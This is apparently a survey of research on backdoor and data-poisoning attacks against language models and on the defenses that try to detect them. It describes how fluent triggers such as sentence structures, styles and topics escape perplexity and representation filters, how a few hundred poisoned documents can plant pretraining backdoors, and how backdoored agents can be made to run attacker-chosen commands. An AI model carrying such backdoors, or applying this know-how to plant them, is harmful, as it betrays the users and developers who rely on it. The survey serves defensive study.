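1. Calculate the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence with GPT-2.
2. Delete the first word, calculate the perplexity p₁ of what is left, and put the word back. Do the same for every other word.
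3. Give each word i the suspicion score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ, which is high if the sentence becomes much more fluent without that word.
4. Remove every word that scores above a threshold, and give the remaining text to the model.

The defender chooses the threshold with a validation set, making it as low as possible without reducing accuracy on normal inputs.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work for the sentence "The food was cf cold". In this example, the full sentence has a perplexity of 400.

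| Deleted word | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 450 | −50 |
| food | 430 | −30 |
| was | 480 | −80 |
| cf | 60 | 340 |
| cold | 390 | 10 |

With a threshold of 50, ONION removes only "cf". The model receives "The food was cold", and the backdoor stays inactive.

Now suppose the trigger is a sentence structure, a subordinate clause followed by a main clause, and the input is "When the food came, it was cold", with a perplexity of 60 (again an invented number). Deleting "the" might lower the perplexity to 55, for a score of 5. Deleting "food", "came" or "was" breaks the sentence and might raise the perplexity to about 150, for a score of −90. No word scores near 50, so the sentence reaches the model unchanged. Lowering the threshold to 4 would remove "the" but leave the structure intact.

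When the trigger is a whole inserted sentence, its words fit together even if the sentence is out of place in the text, so deleting one of them may not make the text much more fluent. ONION may then remove only some of the trigger's words and leave enough to activate the backdoor.

### What ONION caught

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on three datasets: 9,612 sentences from film reviews, 14,102 tweets, some of them offensive, and 30,399 sentences from news articles on four topics. They used two models, an LSTM and BERT, and tested BERT both immediately after the poisoned training and after further training on clean data.

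ONION was tested against five attacks, all of which insert something into the text. Across every combination tested, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on ordinary inputs by about one point. The table gives the average reduction for each attack.

| Inserted trigger | Average fall in attack success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Moderately common words | 78 |
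| Very common words | 65 |
| Rare words | 49 |
| Rare words, in an attack built to survive further training | 41 |
| A fixed sentence | 38 |

ONION did better against more common trigger words than against rare ones, even though rare words hurt fluency the most. One possible reason is that the models learned the rare words more thoroughly. In the tweets and news articles, the attacks inserted several trigger words at once, so one strongly learned word could activate the backdoor even if ONION had removed the others.

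In one test on BERT, ONION's effectiveness depended largely on whether it removed the trigger itself. Each film-review sentence contained one rare word as the trigger. ONION removed that word from 76% of the sentences, and the attack then succeeded 18% of the time. When the word stayed in, the attack succeeded every time, however many other words ONION had removed.

ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean sentence, though 71% of clean sentences lost none. Most of the deleted words were rare. In a review about an actor's move from the "little screen" to the big one, ONION correctly removed the trigger "mn" but also removed "screen". A sentiment classifier can usually still label a sentence correctly after such deletions, but they might cause errors in a model that has to follow detailed instructions. These experiments did not test such a model.

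The researchers also tried ONION on training data, which is closer to ordinary sanitization. They removed outlier words from the film-review training set before training. With BERT, this reduced the success rate of the three word-insertion attacks by 77 to 87 points, more than cleaning the inputs had, but reduced that of the sentence-insertion attack by only three points. ONION edits training examples instead of discarding them, and the researchers explain that the leftover words of the sentence can still act as triggers.

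### Sentence structure as a trigger

*Hidden Killer* tested ONION against a trigger that is a sentence structure rather than a particular added word or sentence. Qi and colleagues compared this trigger with the two older kinds on the same three tasks as the ONION tests. The table shows the attack success rate for BERT before and after ONION cleaned the inputs.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Tweets | News |
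|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% → 40% | 100% → 53% | 100% → 52% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% → 81% | 100% → 59% | 100% → 37% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% → 98.0% | 99.2% → 98.9% | 99.9% → 97.7% |

Across all the models and datasets, ONION reduced the structural trigger's success rate by an average of less than 1.2 points. The backdoors were unusually strong because the researchers poisoned 20% of BERT's training examples in these tests. A weaker backdoor would probably have succeeded less often even without ONION, but this doesn't explain the difference between the triggers. ONION removed many of the inserted words but left the structure almost untouched.

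Ranking whole examples by perplexity would not have worked any better on the film reviews. Sentences with the structural trigger had an average perplexity of 187 under GPT-2, compared with 224 for normal sentences, 249 for those with an inserted sentence and 302 for those with inserted words. A filter that discards the least fluent text would therefore tend to discard clean sentences before those with the structural trigger.

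Human annotators did no better when they looked at 160 normal sentences and 40 poisoned ones and judged whether a machine had altered each of them. Their F1 score combines how much of the poison they found with how often they were right when they called a sentence altered. Out of 100, they scored 87 for the inserted sentence, 73 for the inserted words and only 10 for the structure.

However, sentences with this structure are not always so fluent. Hou, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger*, measured the perplexity of all three kinds of poisoned text again. The structural trigger still had the lowest perplexity on film reviews and tweets, but on news articles it had the highest, at 324, compared with 226 for inserted words and 287 for an inserted sentence.

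Hou and colleagues planted the backdoors in three newer language models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. ONION reduced the success of the inserted triggers by an average of more than 47 points, but that of the structural trigger by 6.4 points. It reduced the success of the news articles by only 4 to 10 points, although they were the least fluent of the three kinds of poisoned text. ONION therefore works only when one or a few words cause the high perplexity.

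Because ONION examines words, the *Hidden Killer* researchers also tried two defenses that rewrite the whole input. One translates it into Chinese and back into English, in the hope that the trigger will be lost along the way. The other rewrites it with a very common sentence structure, and the researchers designed it specifically to stop their own attack. These are the results for BERT on film reviews:

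| Defense | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Accuracy of a model with no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Translation and back | 50% | 54% | 92% | 85% |
| Rewriting the structure | 58% | 66% | 62% | 82% |

Rewriting the sentence structure weakened the attack considerably, but it required knowing what kind of trigger to remove, and the attack still succeeded more than half the time. Some of those successes may be ordinary mistakes by the model, since rewriting also made a clean model less accurate. Qi and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy makes both defenses impractical.

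That conclusion may no longer hold for translation. When Hou and colleagues repeated the test on film reviews with their larger models, translating the inputs reduced the structural trigger's success rate from 82–94% to 50–64%. It lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by less than four points, a much smaller loss than BERT's. The attack still succeeded far too often for a defender to rely on translation alone.

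### Styles, topics and fluent poison

Some style triggers make poisoned text much more fluent than clean text. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* that instructions in a step-by-step style had a perplexity of 10.75 under LLaMA-3.1, compared with 19.12 for clean instructions.

Poisoned inputs can have low perplexity even when the trigger is not natural language. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a trigger that was not a fluent phrase and found that poisoned inputs still had lower average perplexity than clean ones under three language models.

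A trigger can also be the subject of a text. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested a perplexity filter on three datasets. The trigger was any text about AI in a set of tweets, a harmless request about certain sensitive health topics in a set of questions for a chatbot, and the formatting of the answer options in a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers scored the inputs with GPT-2 and set the cut-off so that the filter would wrongly flag at most 5% of clean examples.

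| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poisoned examples caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Chatbot questions | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

Flagging examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poison, so the filter did worse than chance on all three datasets. The result for tweets is not very surprising, because tweets in general are full of slang, abbreviations and fragments, and people writing about AI may use more conventional sentences. Any topic that people tend to write about in conventional sentences could produce the same effect.

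The same problem appears in training data for reasoning models, which learn from written-out chains of thought. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) compared the perplexity scores of 100 poisoned reasoning traces with those of 100 clean ones and found that the scores overlapped too much to separate the two groups.

### Stronger language models and lower thresholds

Replacing GPT-2 with a larger, newer language model would not necessarily help the filter catch these attacks. Language models improve partly by assigning higher probabilities to well-written text, and the poisoned text in these attacks is well written. A better model probably would make fewer mistakes about clean text. For example, it might not flag the remark about cynical social commentary, which is a perfectly good sentence, and the defender would then waste less time on false alarms.

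The tests that Wei and colleagues ran with ONION support this. They replaced GPT-2 with two newer models, Mistral and LLaMA-3.1, and counted an input as suspicious if any of its words scored above a threshold based on clean text. On two datasets, one of general instructions and one of customer support tickets, ONION flagged:

- 78.5% to 83% of inputs with an inserted meaningless word
- 8% to 10% of inputs with an inserted sentence
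- 0% to 11% of inputs in one of six styles
- 1.5% to 3% of clean inputs

The highest figure for style triggers comes from informal language in the general instructions. In 20 of the 24 tests of style triggers, ONION flagged the poisoned inputs no more often than the clean ones. It never flagged the biblical style, although a human reader would probably notice it immediately. Biblical English is unusual in a modern support ticket, but language models are trained on a lot of it, and once a sentence has started that way, the rest is fairly predictable.

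Results on Hindi text are slightly more favorable to newer models. In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of the training data for several classifiers. The trigger was either an uncommon Hindi word or an ordinary sentence meaning "I bought last week". They then discarded every training example whose perplexity was above the 95th percentile for clean text and retrained the classifiers. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over three classifiers and three datasets.

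| Trigger | No filter | Filter using GPT-2 | Filter using Gemma-2B | Filter using LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon word | 53% | 31% | 23% | 31% |
| Ordinary sentence | 62% | 42% | 37% | 26% |

All three filters helped, and both newer models did better than GPT-2 on the ordinary sentence. But LLaMA-2, the largest of the three, did no better than GPT-2 on the uncommon word, and no filter brought the attack's success rate below 23%. The improvement is a little hard to explain, because the triggers raised average perplexity by only 0.57 for the word and 1.16 for the sentence. With increases that small, the filter should have removed much of the poison only if the perplexities were very low to begin with. The experiment suggests that perplexity can sometimes reveal fluent triggers, but a defender would have to find out which model detects them without knowing the trigger.

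A perplexity filter with a cut-off at the 95th percentile of clean text flags about 5% of clean examples, however good the language model is. To set the cut-off, the defender needs some text that is known to be clean.

Lowering the threshold catches more text of every kind, but for inserted words the benefit can outweigh the harm. Qi and colleagues found that lowering ONION's threshold on film reviews reduced the success of all the attacks they tried and hardly affected accuracy. The trigger words had much higher suspicion scores than most ordinary words, so the threshold could be lowered without catching many ordinary words.

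When the poison is more fluent than the clean data, a perplexity filter can't remove much of it without also discarding much of the clean data. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned tweets and 233 for clean ones. To catch half of the poisoned tweets, the defender would have to discard everything above 59, including more than half of the clean tweets and probably a large majority. Even for the exam questions, where the two groups were much closer, catching half of the poison would mean discarding more than half of the clean questions.

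A moderate threshold can also raise the poisoning rate slightly, as the older representation filters did on CIFAR-10. If a dataset contains 10,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones, a filter with the same removal rates as on the exam questions removes 500 clean examples and about three poisoned ones. The poisoning rate relative to the clean data then rises from 1% to 1.02%.

In a mixed dataset, a perplexity filter would discard clean examples mostly from the less formal sources. GPT-2 gave ordinary tweets a median perplexity more than nine times that of exam questions, so a single cut-off would remove many tweets before it removed any questions. A defender would need at least a separate threshold for each source.

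Wu and colleagues suggest that reversing the filter to discard the most fluent examples may help. By their figures, a randomly chosen poisoned example has lower perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time for the tweets and 92% for the chatbot questions, but only 59% for the exam questions. A defender who knew that the poison was unusually fluent could therefore catch much of it among the tweets and chatbot questions.

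But the same filter would keep the meaningless tokens that ordinary perplexity filters are good at finding. A defender who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would have to discard text from both ends of the perplexity range. Discarding 5% of the clean data at each end would double the loss to 10%, including some of the best-written text in the dataset.

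## Why natural-looking triggers escape both families of filter

One family of filters, which includes RONI, measures the harm a training example does. The other measures how unusual an example is in its raw features, learned representation or wording. A poisoned example with a natural-looking trigger can get past both, because it does little harm until the trigger appears and it resembles the text around it. Some researchers argue that no general method can do better without assumptions about the data or the attack. In language model pretraining, the poison can also be so rare that most of the text discarded by even a good filter would be clean.

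### What each method depends on

| Method | What it measures | What makes poison detectable | Why a fluent trigger may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| RONI | Extra errors on validation messages | The example causes errors on those messages | The validation messages don't contain the trigger |
| Certified bound | The highest average loss an attack could cause | The attack raises the average | Inputs with the trigger are too rare to affect the average |
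| Distance filters (sphere, slab, nearest neighbor) | Distance from other examples in raw features | The poison lies farther out than clean data | Ordinary text lies within the normal range of a varied corpus |
| Representation filters (spectral signatures, activation clustering) | Separation between groups of encodings | The network encodes the poison as a distinct and large enough group | The group may be too small, or distinct only in a layer that the filter ignores |
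| Perplexity filters and ONION | Improbable words | The poison contains such words | Fluent text contains few of them |

A rare trigger gives a harm-based method little to detect. Suppose, as an invented example, that a trigger phrase occurs in one ordinary message in 10,000. A validation set of 50 messages then has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. If the poisoned model has a loss of 5 on messages with the phrase, the backdoor raises the average loss by at most 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A certified bound of 0.14 on the average loss would allow a loss of 5 on as many as 2.8% of inputs.

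The average harm also shrinks quickly as poison becomes rarer. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on partly corrupted data with matching clean models. Perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoning rate. They proved that, for a smooth loss near its minimum, the increase is generally proportional to the square of the rate, so cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the harm to a hundredth. Their trained models followed other exponents, which changed with model size and training time. The study didn't measure backdoors, but it suggests that average quality is a poor way to detect rare poison.

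Distance filters have a different problem, because a trigger can move an example much less than clean examples differ from each other. Suppose each feature is the count of one word in a film review. A trigger sentence of ten different words raises ten counts by one, which moves the review by √10, or about 3.2. Two clean reviews that differ by one in each of 225 counts are 15 apart. A trigger that is only a sentence structure may change the counts even less, since counts ignore word order. The wrong label might still reveal the example, but Paudice and colleagues found flipped labels much harder to detect than optimized poison.

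General-purpose anomaly detectors for text may not help much either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them against a topic-based attack, using 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. Each detector flagged the most anomalous 2% of the examples. Most versions found no poison, and the best missed most of the poisoned examples, with an F1 score of 38 out of 100.

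The argument that natural-looking triggers escape filtering is weakest for representation filters. A backdoor works only if the network responds differently to inputs with the trigger, so their encodings must differ somewhere from those of clean inputs, however fluent the trigger is. DAN detected a fluent trigger sentence for this reason, but a filter for training data can still miss the difference if there are few poisoned examples or if the clean examples vary more in another direction.

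### Triggers and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, including Aleksander Mądry, one of the inventors of spectral signatures, argue that the difficulty does not come only from the choice of measurement. Filters like spectral signatures borrow from robust statistics, which can find bad data because it assumes something about the good data, for example that extreme values are very rare. Nobody has a comparable description of how natural images are distributed. Without one, they argue, a trigger cannot be told apart from other features of the data, such as a background or a pair of ears.

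One example from Khaddaj and colleagues uses ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs with "tennis ball" as a category. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make a normally trained classifier label it "tennis ball", so the ball works as a trigger even though nobody poisoned the data. The paper also cites earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made a model more likely to label them as deer.

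In another example they did change the data, pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats but keeping the labels correct. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to classify any photograph as a cat when a hat was added. A hat on a cat is a little odd, but so are many pictures on the internet, and the group asks whether anyone should expect a detection method to flag it.

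Natural triggers exist in text too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports phrases that change the output of a sentiment classifier trained on clean data, much as planted triggers do in poisoned classifiers. The same study found a trigger that made a normally trained image classifier label every tested picture of a cat as a bird.

If triggers and features are alike, a defense can only work by assuming something that separates them. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by what they assume and describe how each assumption can fail:

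- Representation filters assume that poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network. Attackers who know this have designed poison that doesn't separate.
- Some defenses assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape. A hat is neither tiny nor a fixed pattern.
- A 2021 defense by Jin and colleagues assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help a model classify clean ones. Poison with correct labels can help.
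- Defenses that split the data among many models and let them vote assume that features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy. In real datasets, some of the accuracy depends on features that only a few examples have.

### How much the argument proves

The tennis ball example shows that a model can respond to a natural feature exactly as it would to a planted trigger, so a defender who finds such a response can't conclude that somebody poisoned the data. The comparison is less convincing for a sanitization filter, because the filter examines training examples, and many backdoor attacks give theirs the wrong label, whereas ImageNet's tennis balls are labeled correctly. A person could spot the error in a truck labeled "deer" without any theory of natural images.

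This objection applies less to the hat example, because the cats keep their correct labels. The hats are also the closer parallel to a natural-looking text trigger, which uses a pattern that already occurs in clean data. However, the hats were visibly pasted on, and the group acknowledges that more careful editing would make them look more natural. The group also used other triggers when it compared defenses later in the paper. The claim that detection is impossible without assumptions is based on these examples, not on a theorem.

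Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a limit on detectors that decide whether a dataset contains backdoored examples. In the version most relevant here, the detector is given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data, but not the distribution of the attacker's examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than a coin toss, and collecting more clean samples doesn't help.

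For example, suppose clean sentences come at random from a list of one million, while the attacker's come at random from 10,000 sentences on the same list, and the defender doesn't know which 10,000. The two sources are very different, but the defender can tell almost nothing from 50 sentences about which source produced them. Any of the sentences could have come from the clean source, so the only clue is that repeats are more common in the attacker's. The chance of any repeat among 50 sentences is about 12% for the attacker's source and 0.1% for the clean one.

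Under Pichler and colleagues' formula, a detector needs at least 83 training examples to guarantee an error rate of 25% or less against every attack of this sort. This minimum grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples, which is enormous for all but very short texts.

The theorem covers only detectors that must work for every conceivable kind of data, most of which is nothing like English. It doesn't apply to a defender who knows something about language or about likely attacks, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can succeed in particular settings. They also complain that almost all papers on defenses report results only for backdoored models and leave out the false alarm rate on clean ones. That rate could be high if clean models have natural triggers of their own.

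*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, removing backdoors from a training set is equivalent to learning a classifier that resists them. At least in that setting, filtering the data is no easier than training a robust model.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Since a defense has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. By a feature they mean any property that an example either has or lacks, such as containing cat ears or a particular red square. Its strength is the amount by which one more training example with the feature improves the model's output on other examples that have it:

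strength(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains k other such examples. The output is a margin, the network's score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other label.

Suppose the margin on pictures with a trigger rises from −4 with no poisoned examples to 6 with 500. Each example adds 0.02 on average. If 500 pictures containing grass raise the margin on other such pictures only from 2 to 3, each adds 0.002, so the trigger is ten times as strong. (These numbers are invented.)

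The assumption has the advantage of being tied to the attack's success. A model trained without poison should rarely give triggered examples the attacker's label, while a successfully poisoned model must do so often, so at some point between the two, adding poisoned examples must make a large difference. The group argues that a natural feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would itself make a better trigger, and a defense would then have no reason to single out the attacker's. This argument is less persuasive for a language model, where the planted behavior may be one that no natural feature produces.

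The defense works as follows:

1. Train a large number of networks, each on a random half of the data. The experiments used 100,000 per attack.
2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts the networks' output on it from which other examples were in the training set. The formula gives every training example a weight, which estimates how much its presence helps.
3. Search for a group of examples that strongly help one another compared with the rest of the data.
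4. Repeat the search from many random starting points and for several group sizes, and give each example a score for how often it turns up in the groups.
5. Discard the 10% of examples with the highest scores and train a new network.

Khaddaj and colleagues proved that an exact search finds precisely the poisoned examples if the backdoor is sufficiently stronger than every other feature of the same size and the linear formulas are accurate. But commercial software took several days to run an exact search on a single instance, so the defense uses an approximate search that the proof doesn't cover.

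They tested it on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, four with wrong labels and four with correct ones. The table shows the range of accuracy on test images with the trigger added, after filtering and retraining. With no defense, accuracy on ordinary images was 86–87%.

| Defense | Attacks with wrong labels | Attacks with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11–50% | 42–76% |
| Activation clustering | 11–49% | 51–83% |
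| SPECTRE | 20–45% (two attacks only) | 51–81% |
| Spectral signatures | 13–78% | 72–86% |
| Jin and colleagues | 85–86% | 71–86% |
| Strongest feature | 83–85% | 84–85% |

The new defense was the only one to keep accuracy above 83% in every test. Jin and colleagues' defense scored one to three points higher in six of the eight tests, but it failed badly in one of the others. SPECTRE did much worse than in Hayase and colleagues' own experiments, and the paper doesn't explain why. Removing a tenth of the data (a fifth in one test) lowered the new defense's accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

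The defense assumes that a working backdoor must be strong at some amount of poison, but it measures strength only when about half of the poison is in the training set. In one test with 5% poison, adding more poisoned examples at that point made no difference, presumably because the network had already learned the backdoor, so the measured strength was about zero. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of half, but they had diagnosed the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned. A real defender would have to try several fractions without being able to check which one worked.

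All the triggers in these tests were small pixel patterns, such as a single black pixel or a black square. In principle the method should suit natural-looking triggers better than other filters do, because it considers only how strongly the examples affect one another, not what a trigger looks like. A sentence structure that activates a backdoor 98% of the time may well be a strong feature. But natural features can be strong too. The paper gives the example of a rare dog breed, which a model quickly learns to recognize from a few pictures. A defense that always discards the strongest 10% of examples might remove rare breeds along with the backdoor, or remove them even when there is no backdoor.

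The compute required is another obstacle. Training 100,000 small image classifiers is possible, but nobody could train a large language model 100,000 times to clean its data.

### 250 documents among billions of words

Researchers long described pretraining attacks by the percentage of data the attacker controls, which implies that larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need to supply more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, varied the amount of clean data for the smaller models, and ran every combination three times. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

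The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 250 documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and the researchers count any increase above 50 as a success.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison was 0.00016% of the total. A filter that discards the most suspicious 5% of that corpus removes 13 billion tokens, or about 31,000 for each poisoned token, even if it catches every poisoned document. With the smallest model's standard 12 billion training tokens, the figure would be about 1,400.

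Developers may be able to tolerate losing 5% of the data, since they already discard most of the text they collect from the web. The larger problem is making sure the discarded 5% contains the poison. If the filter's scores are unrelated to the poison, it will remove only about 12 or 13 of the 250 poisoned documents. People also can't easily check what the filter flags, because nearly all of it will be harmless.

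If an attacker supplies 250 documents, removing 150 of them would be enough, because the remaining 100 were too few in these experiments. But the attacker could supply 2,500, and a filter that catches 90% of those still leaves 250. It would have to catch 96% to leave only 100.

Rare poisons are especially hard for representation filters to detect. If the whole corpus were treated as one class, the separation condition for spectral signatures would require a gap of about 1,900σ at this poisoning rate. That condition is stricter than necessary, but raw pretraining text has no class labels, so the defender couldn't narrow the search by examining one label at a time.

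The experiments tested how much poison an attack needs, not whether the poison can be hidden. The documents contained long stretches of random tokens, which a perplexity filter could probably rank near the top, though it would also flag other garbled web text. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The German was machine-translated and presumably much more fluent than random tokens. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the trigger was still a string of made-up, Latin-looking words, so these experiments did not test natural-looking triggers either.

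Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The paper also reports that its pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

A fixed number of poisoned documents may not be enough for every kind of attack. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the success of a subtler fine-tuning attack depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples.

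### Larger and more natural attacks in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, produced backdoors that did survive post-training. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker had chosen. The researchers compared a rare string of symbols with a natural-looking trigger, an ordinary file path containing a company's name.

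After all the training, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. Paths that never appeared in the poisoned data also worked. The natural-looking trigger was therefore both harder to notice and much more effective, although the two kinds of trigger appeared in different kinds of prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

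Ordinary performance tests gave no warning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and an unpoisoned one scored 58.3%.

Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need to catch nearly all of the poison, and that poison written as ordinary prose gives anomaly filters little to detect. This is plausible, but their experiments measured the attack and did not test whether any filter could stop it. Their poison also made up 0.1% of the corpus, a far larger share than in Souly and colleagues' study. Discarding 5% of the corpus would therefore remove 50 tokens for each poisoned one, compared with 31,000 at that study's poisoning rate.

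They tested much smaller amounts of poison only with the rare string. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. The strongest evidence for very rare poison and for natural-looking triggers therefore comes from different experiments. Neither study shows that a few hundred fluent documents can plant a natural-looking trigger that survives post-training.

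In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether fluent poison would get through filters that developers already use. They replaced real comments on archived web pages with poisoned ones, without posting anything online, and ran the extracted text through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open collection of pretraining text. About 5.5% of the pages with poisoned comments survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments.

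These filters are very strict but give little protection, because they discard clean pages almost as readily as poisoned ones. They check each page as a whole for problems such as repetition, the wrong language and low quality. The poisoned comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so most of the text the filters checked was probably not written by the attacker.

Graf and colleagues also examined having a language model rewrite the training text, a step some developers now add. Rewriting removed the signal from unnatural poison, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims in poison written to sound natural. Those claims were meant to change a model's opinions, for example about rival car makers, and did not involve a trigger. Still, the result suggests that cleaning methods that work well on strange text may leave much natural-sounding poison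 in place.

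## Defenses that use signals other than distance and fluency

A fluent trigger can hide a poisoned example among clean text, but it still has to control the model's behavior. Several defenses look for signs of that control or try to break it. The strongest-feature defense took a similar approach but required training 100,000 networks. The defenses below need much less computation because they leave the poison in the training data and deal with its effects after the model has learned from it. Some check the model's inputs or outputs during use, but the backdoor remains, so the checks have to keep running. Others repair the model with further training, which doesn't identify the poisoned examples or protect the next model trained on the same data.

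### Swapping the words and keeping the structure

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early defense against sentence-structure triggers. It checks inputs to a text classifier, on the basis that if a sentence's structure controls its label, the label should stay the same even when the words change to mean something else.

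The defense replaces the words that carry most of the meaning. It keeps punctuation, rare words and function words such as "when", "if" and "the", because a trigger is likely to depend on these. To find replacements, the defender gives the classifier common words one at a time and notes which it links most strongly to each label. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word but be associated with a different label. In one of the paper's examples, "a loving little film of considerable appeal" becomes "a cutting little crazy of mad drag", and the prediction changes from positive to negative, as it should for a clean sentence.

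The defender makes ten random versions of each input. A version counts as suspicious if the classifier still gives the original label with a probability above 0.9. If more than eight of the ten versions are suspicious, the defense flags the input.

Li and colleagues tested it on film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries, using five sentence structures as triggers. The table shows the results for BERT. Each range covers the five structures, and the last column is calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

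| Dataset | Caught by token substitution | Caught by ONION | Caught by rewriting the structure | Clean inputs wrongly flagged by token substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94–99% | 2–9% | 21–52% | 7–14% |
| News | 88–100% | 3–25% | 21–82% | 2–7% |
| Encyclopedia | 95–99% | 2–18% | 4–68% | 3–5% |

The detection rates are excellent, but half the inputs in these tests were poisoned. Triggers would be much rarer in normal use, so false alarms could easily outnumber real detections, as with RONI.

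Style triggers were harder to catch. With BERT, the defense found 87% of triggered encyclopedia entries, 78% of news articles and 47% of film reviews. The last figure is low partly because the attack succeeded on only 66% of film reviews. The defense did worst against BITE, which adds words already associated with the target label. BITE succeeded on 83% of film reviews, and the defense caught 14%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the trigger lies in words that shouldn't affect the prediction. A topic trigger breaks this assumption because the words that reveal the topic are among those the defense replaces.

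The method can also help a developer clean the training data later. In every test, the most common structure among the flagged sentences was the attacker's trigger, so the developer could search the training set for that structure.

### Watching the model's confidence

Token substitution requires a label to compare, which a model that writes text doesn't produce. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead monitors how confident a language model is as it writes. It uses only the probability of each token the model chooses, so unlike DAN, it doesn't need access to the model's internal layers.

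The defense relies on repetition in the training data. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples so that they all have the same response, and the model goes through the data three times. It trains on the attacker's response 3,000 times and on each clean response three times. When the trigger appears, the model reproduces the attacker's response with almost no uncertainty. In normal writing, its confidence drops wherever several continuations are plausible.

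ConfGuard flags the output and stops the model when it generates more than ten consecutive tokens, each with a probability above 0.99. Responses took an average of 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 seconds without it, while ONION doubled the response time.

The researchers tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions and one set of chat requests. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure, and biblical, Shakespearean and poetic styles. The table compares ConfGuard with two fluency-based defenses on Llama-3.1 when the trigger was a sentence structure. Each cell gives the share of triggered inputs caught, followed by the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged.

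| Defense | Social questions | General knowledge questions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 94% / 44% | 96% / 14% | 63% / 4% |
| ONION | 1% / 1% | 2% / 0% | 7% / 2% |
| ConfGuard | 100% / 0% | 99% / 0% | 99% / 5% |

The perplexity filter did better here than in many earlier tests, but it raised many false alarms on the social questions. Rewriting a multiple-choice question to fit a particular sentence structure may make it quite awkward.

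In every reported test on all three models, ConfGuard caught at least 86% of inputs with structure or style triggers. Its false alarm rate stayed below 8% on chat, but on the general knowledge questions it averaged 19% for Qwen2.5 in the main tests and reached 60% in one variation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned similar questions, which would make it unusually confident about clean answers. On the same questions, ConfGuard also caught fewer triggered inputs when less of the training data was poisoned, presumably because the model had seen the attacker's response less often.

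All the planted responses in these tests were fixed strings, such as a link or a command to download and run a script. A backdoor that makes a model slant its opinions or comply with any harmful request produces different wording each time, so there may be no long run of near-certain tokens to detect.

### Checking whether the model still refuses

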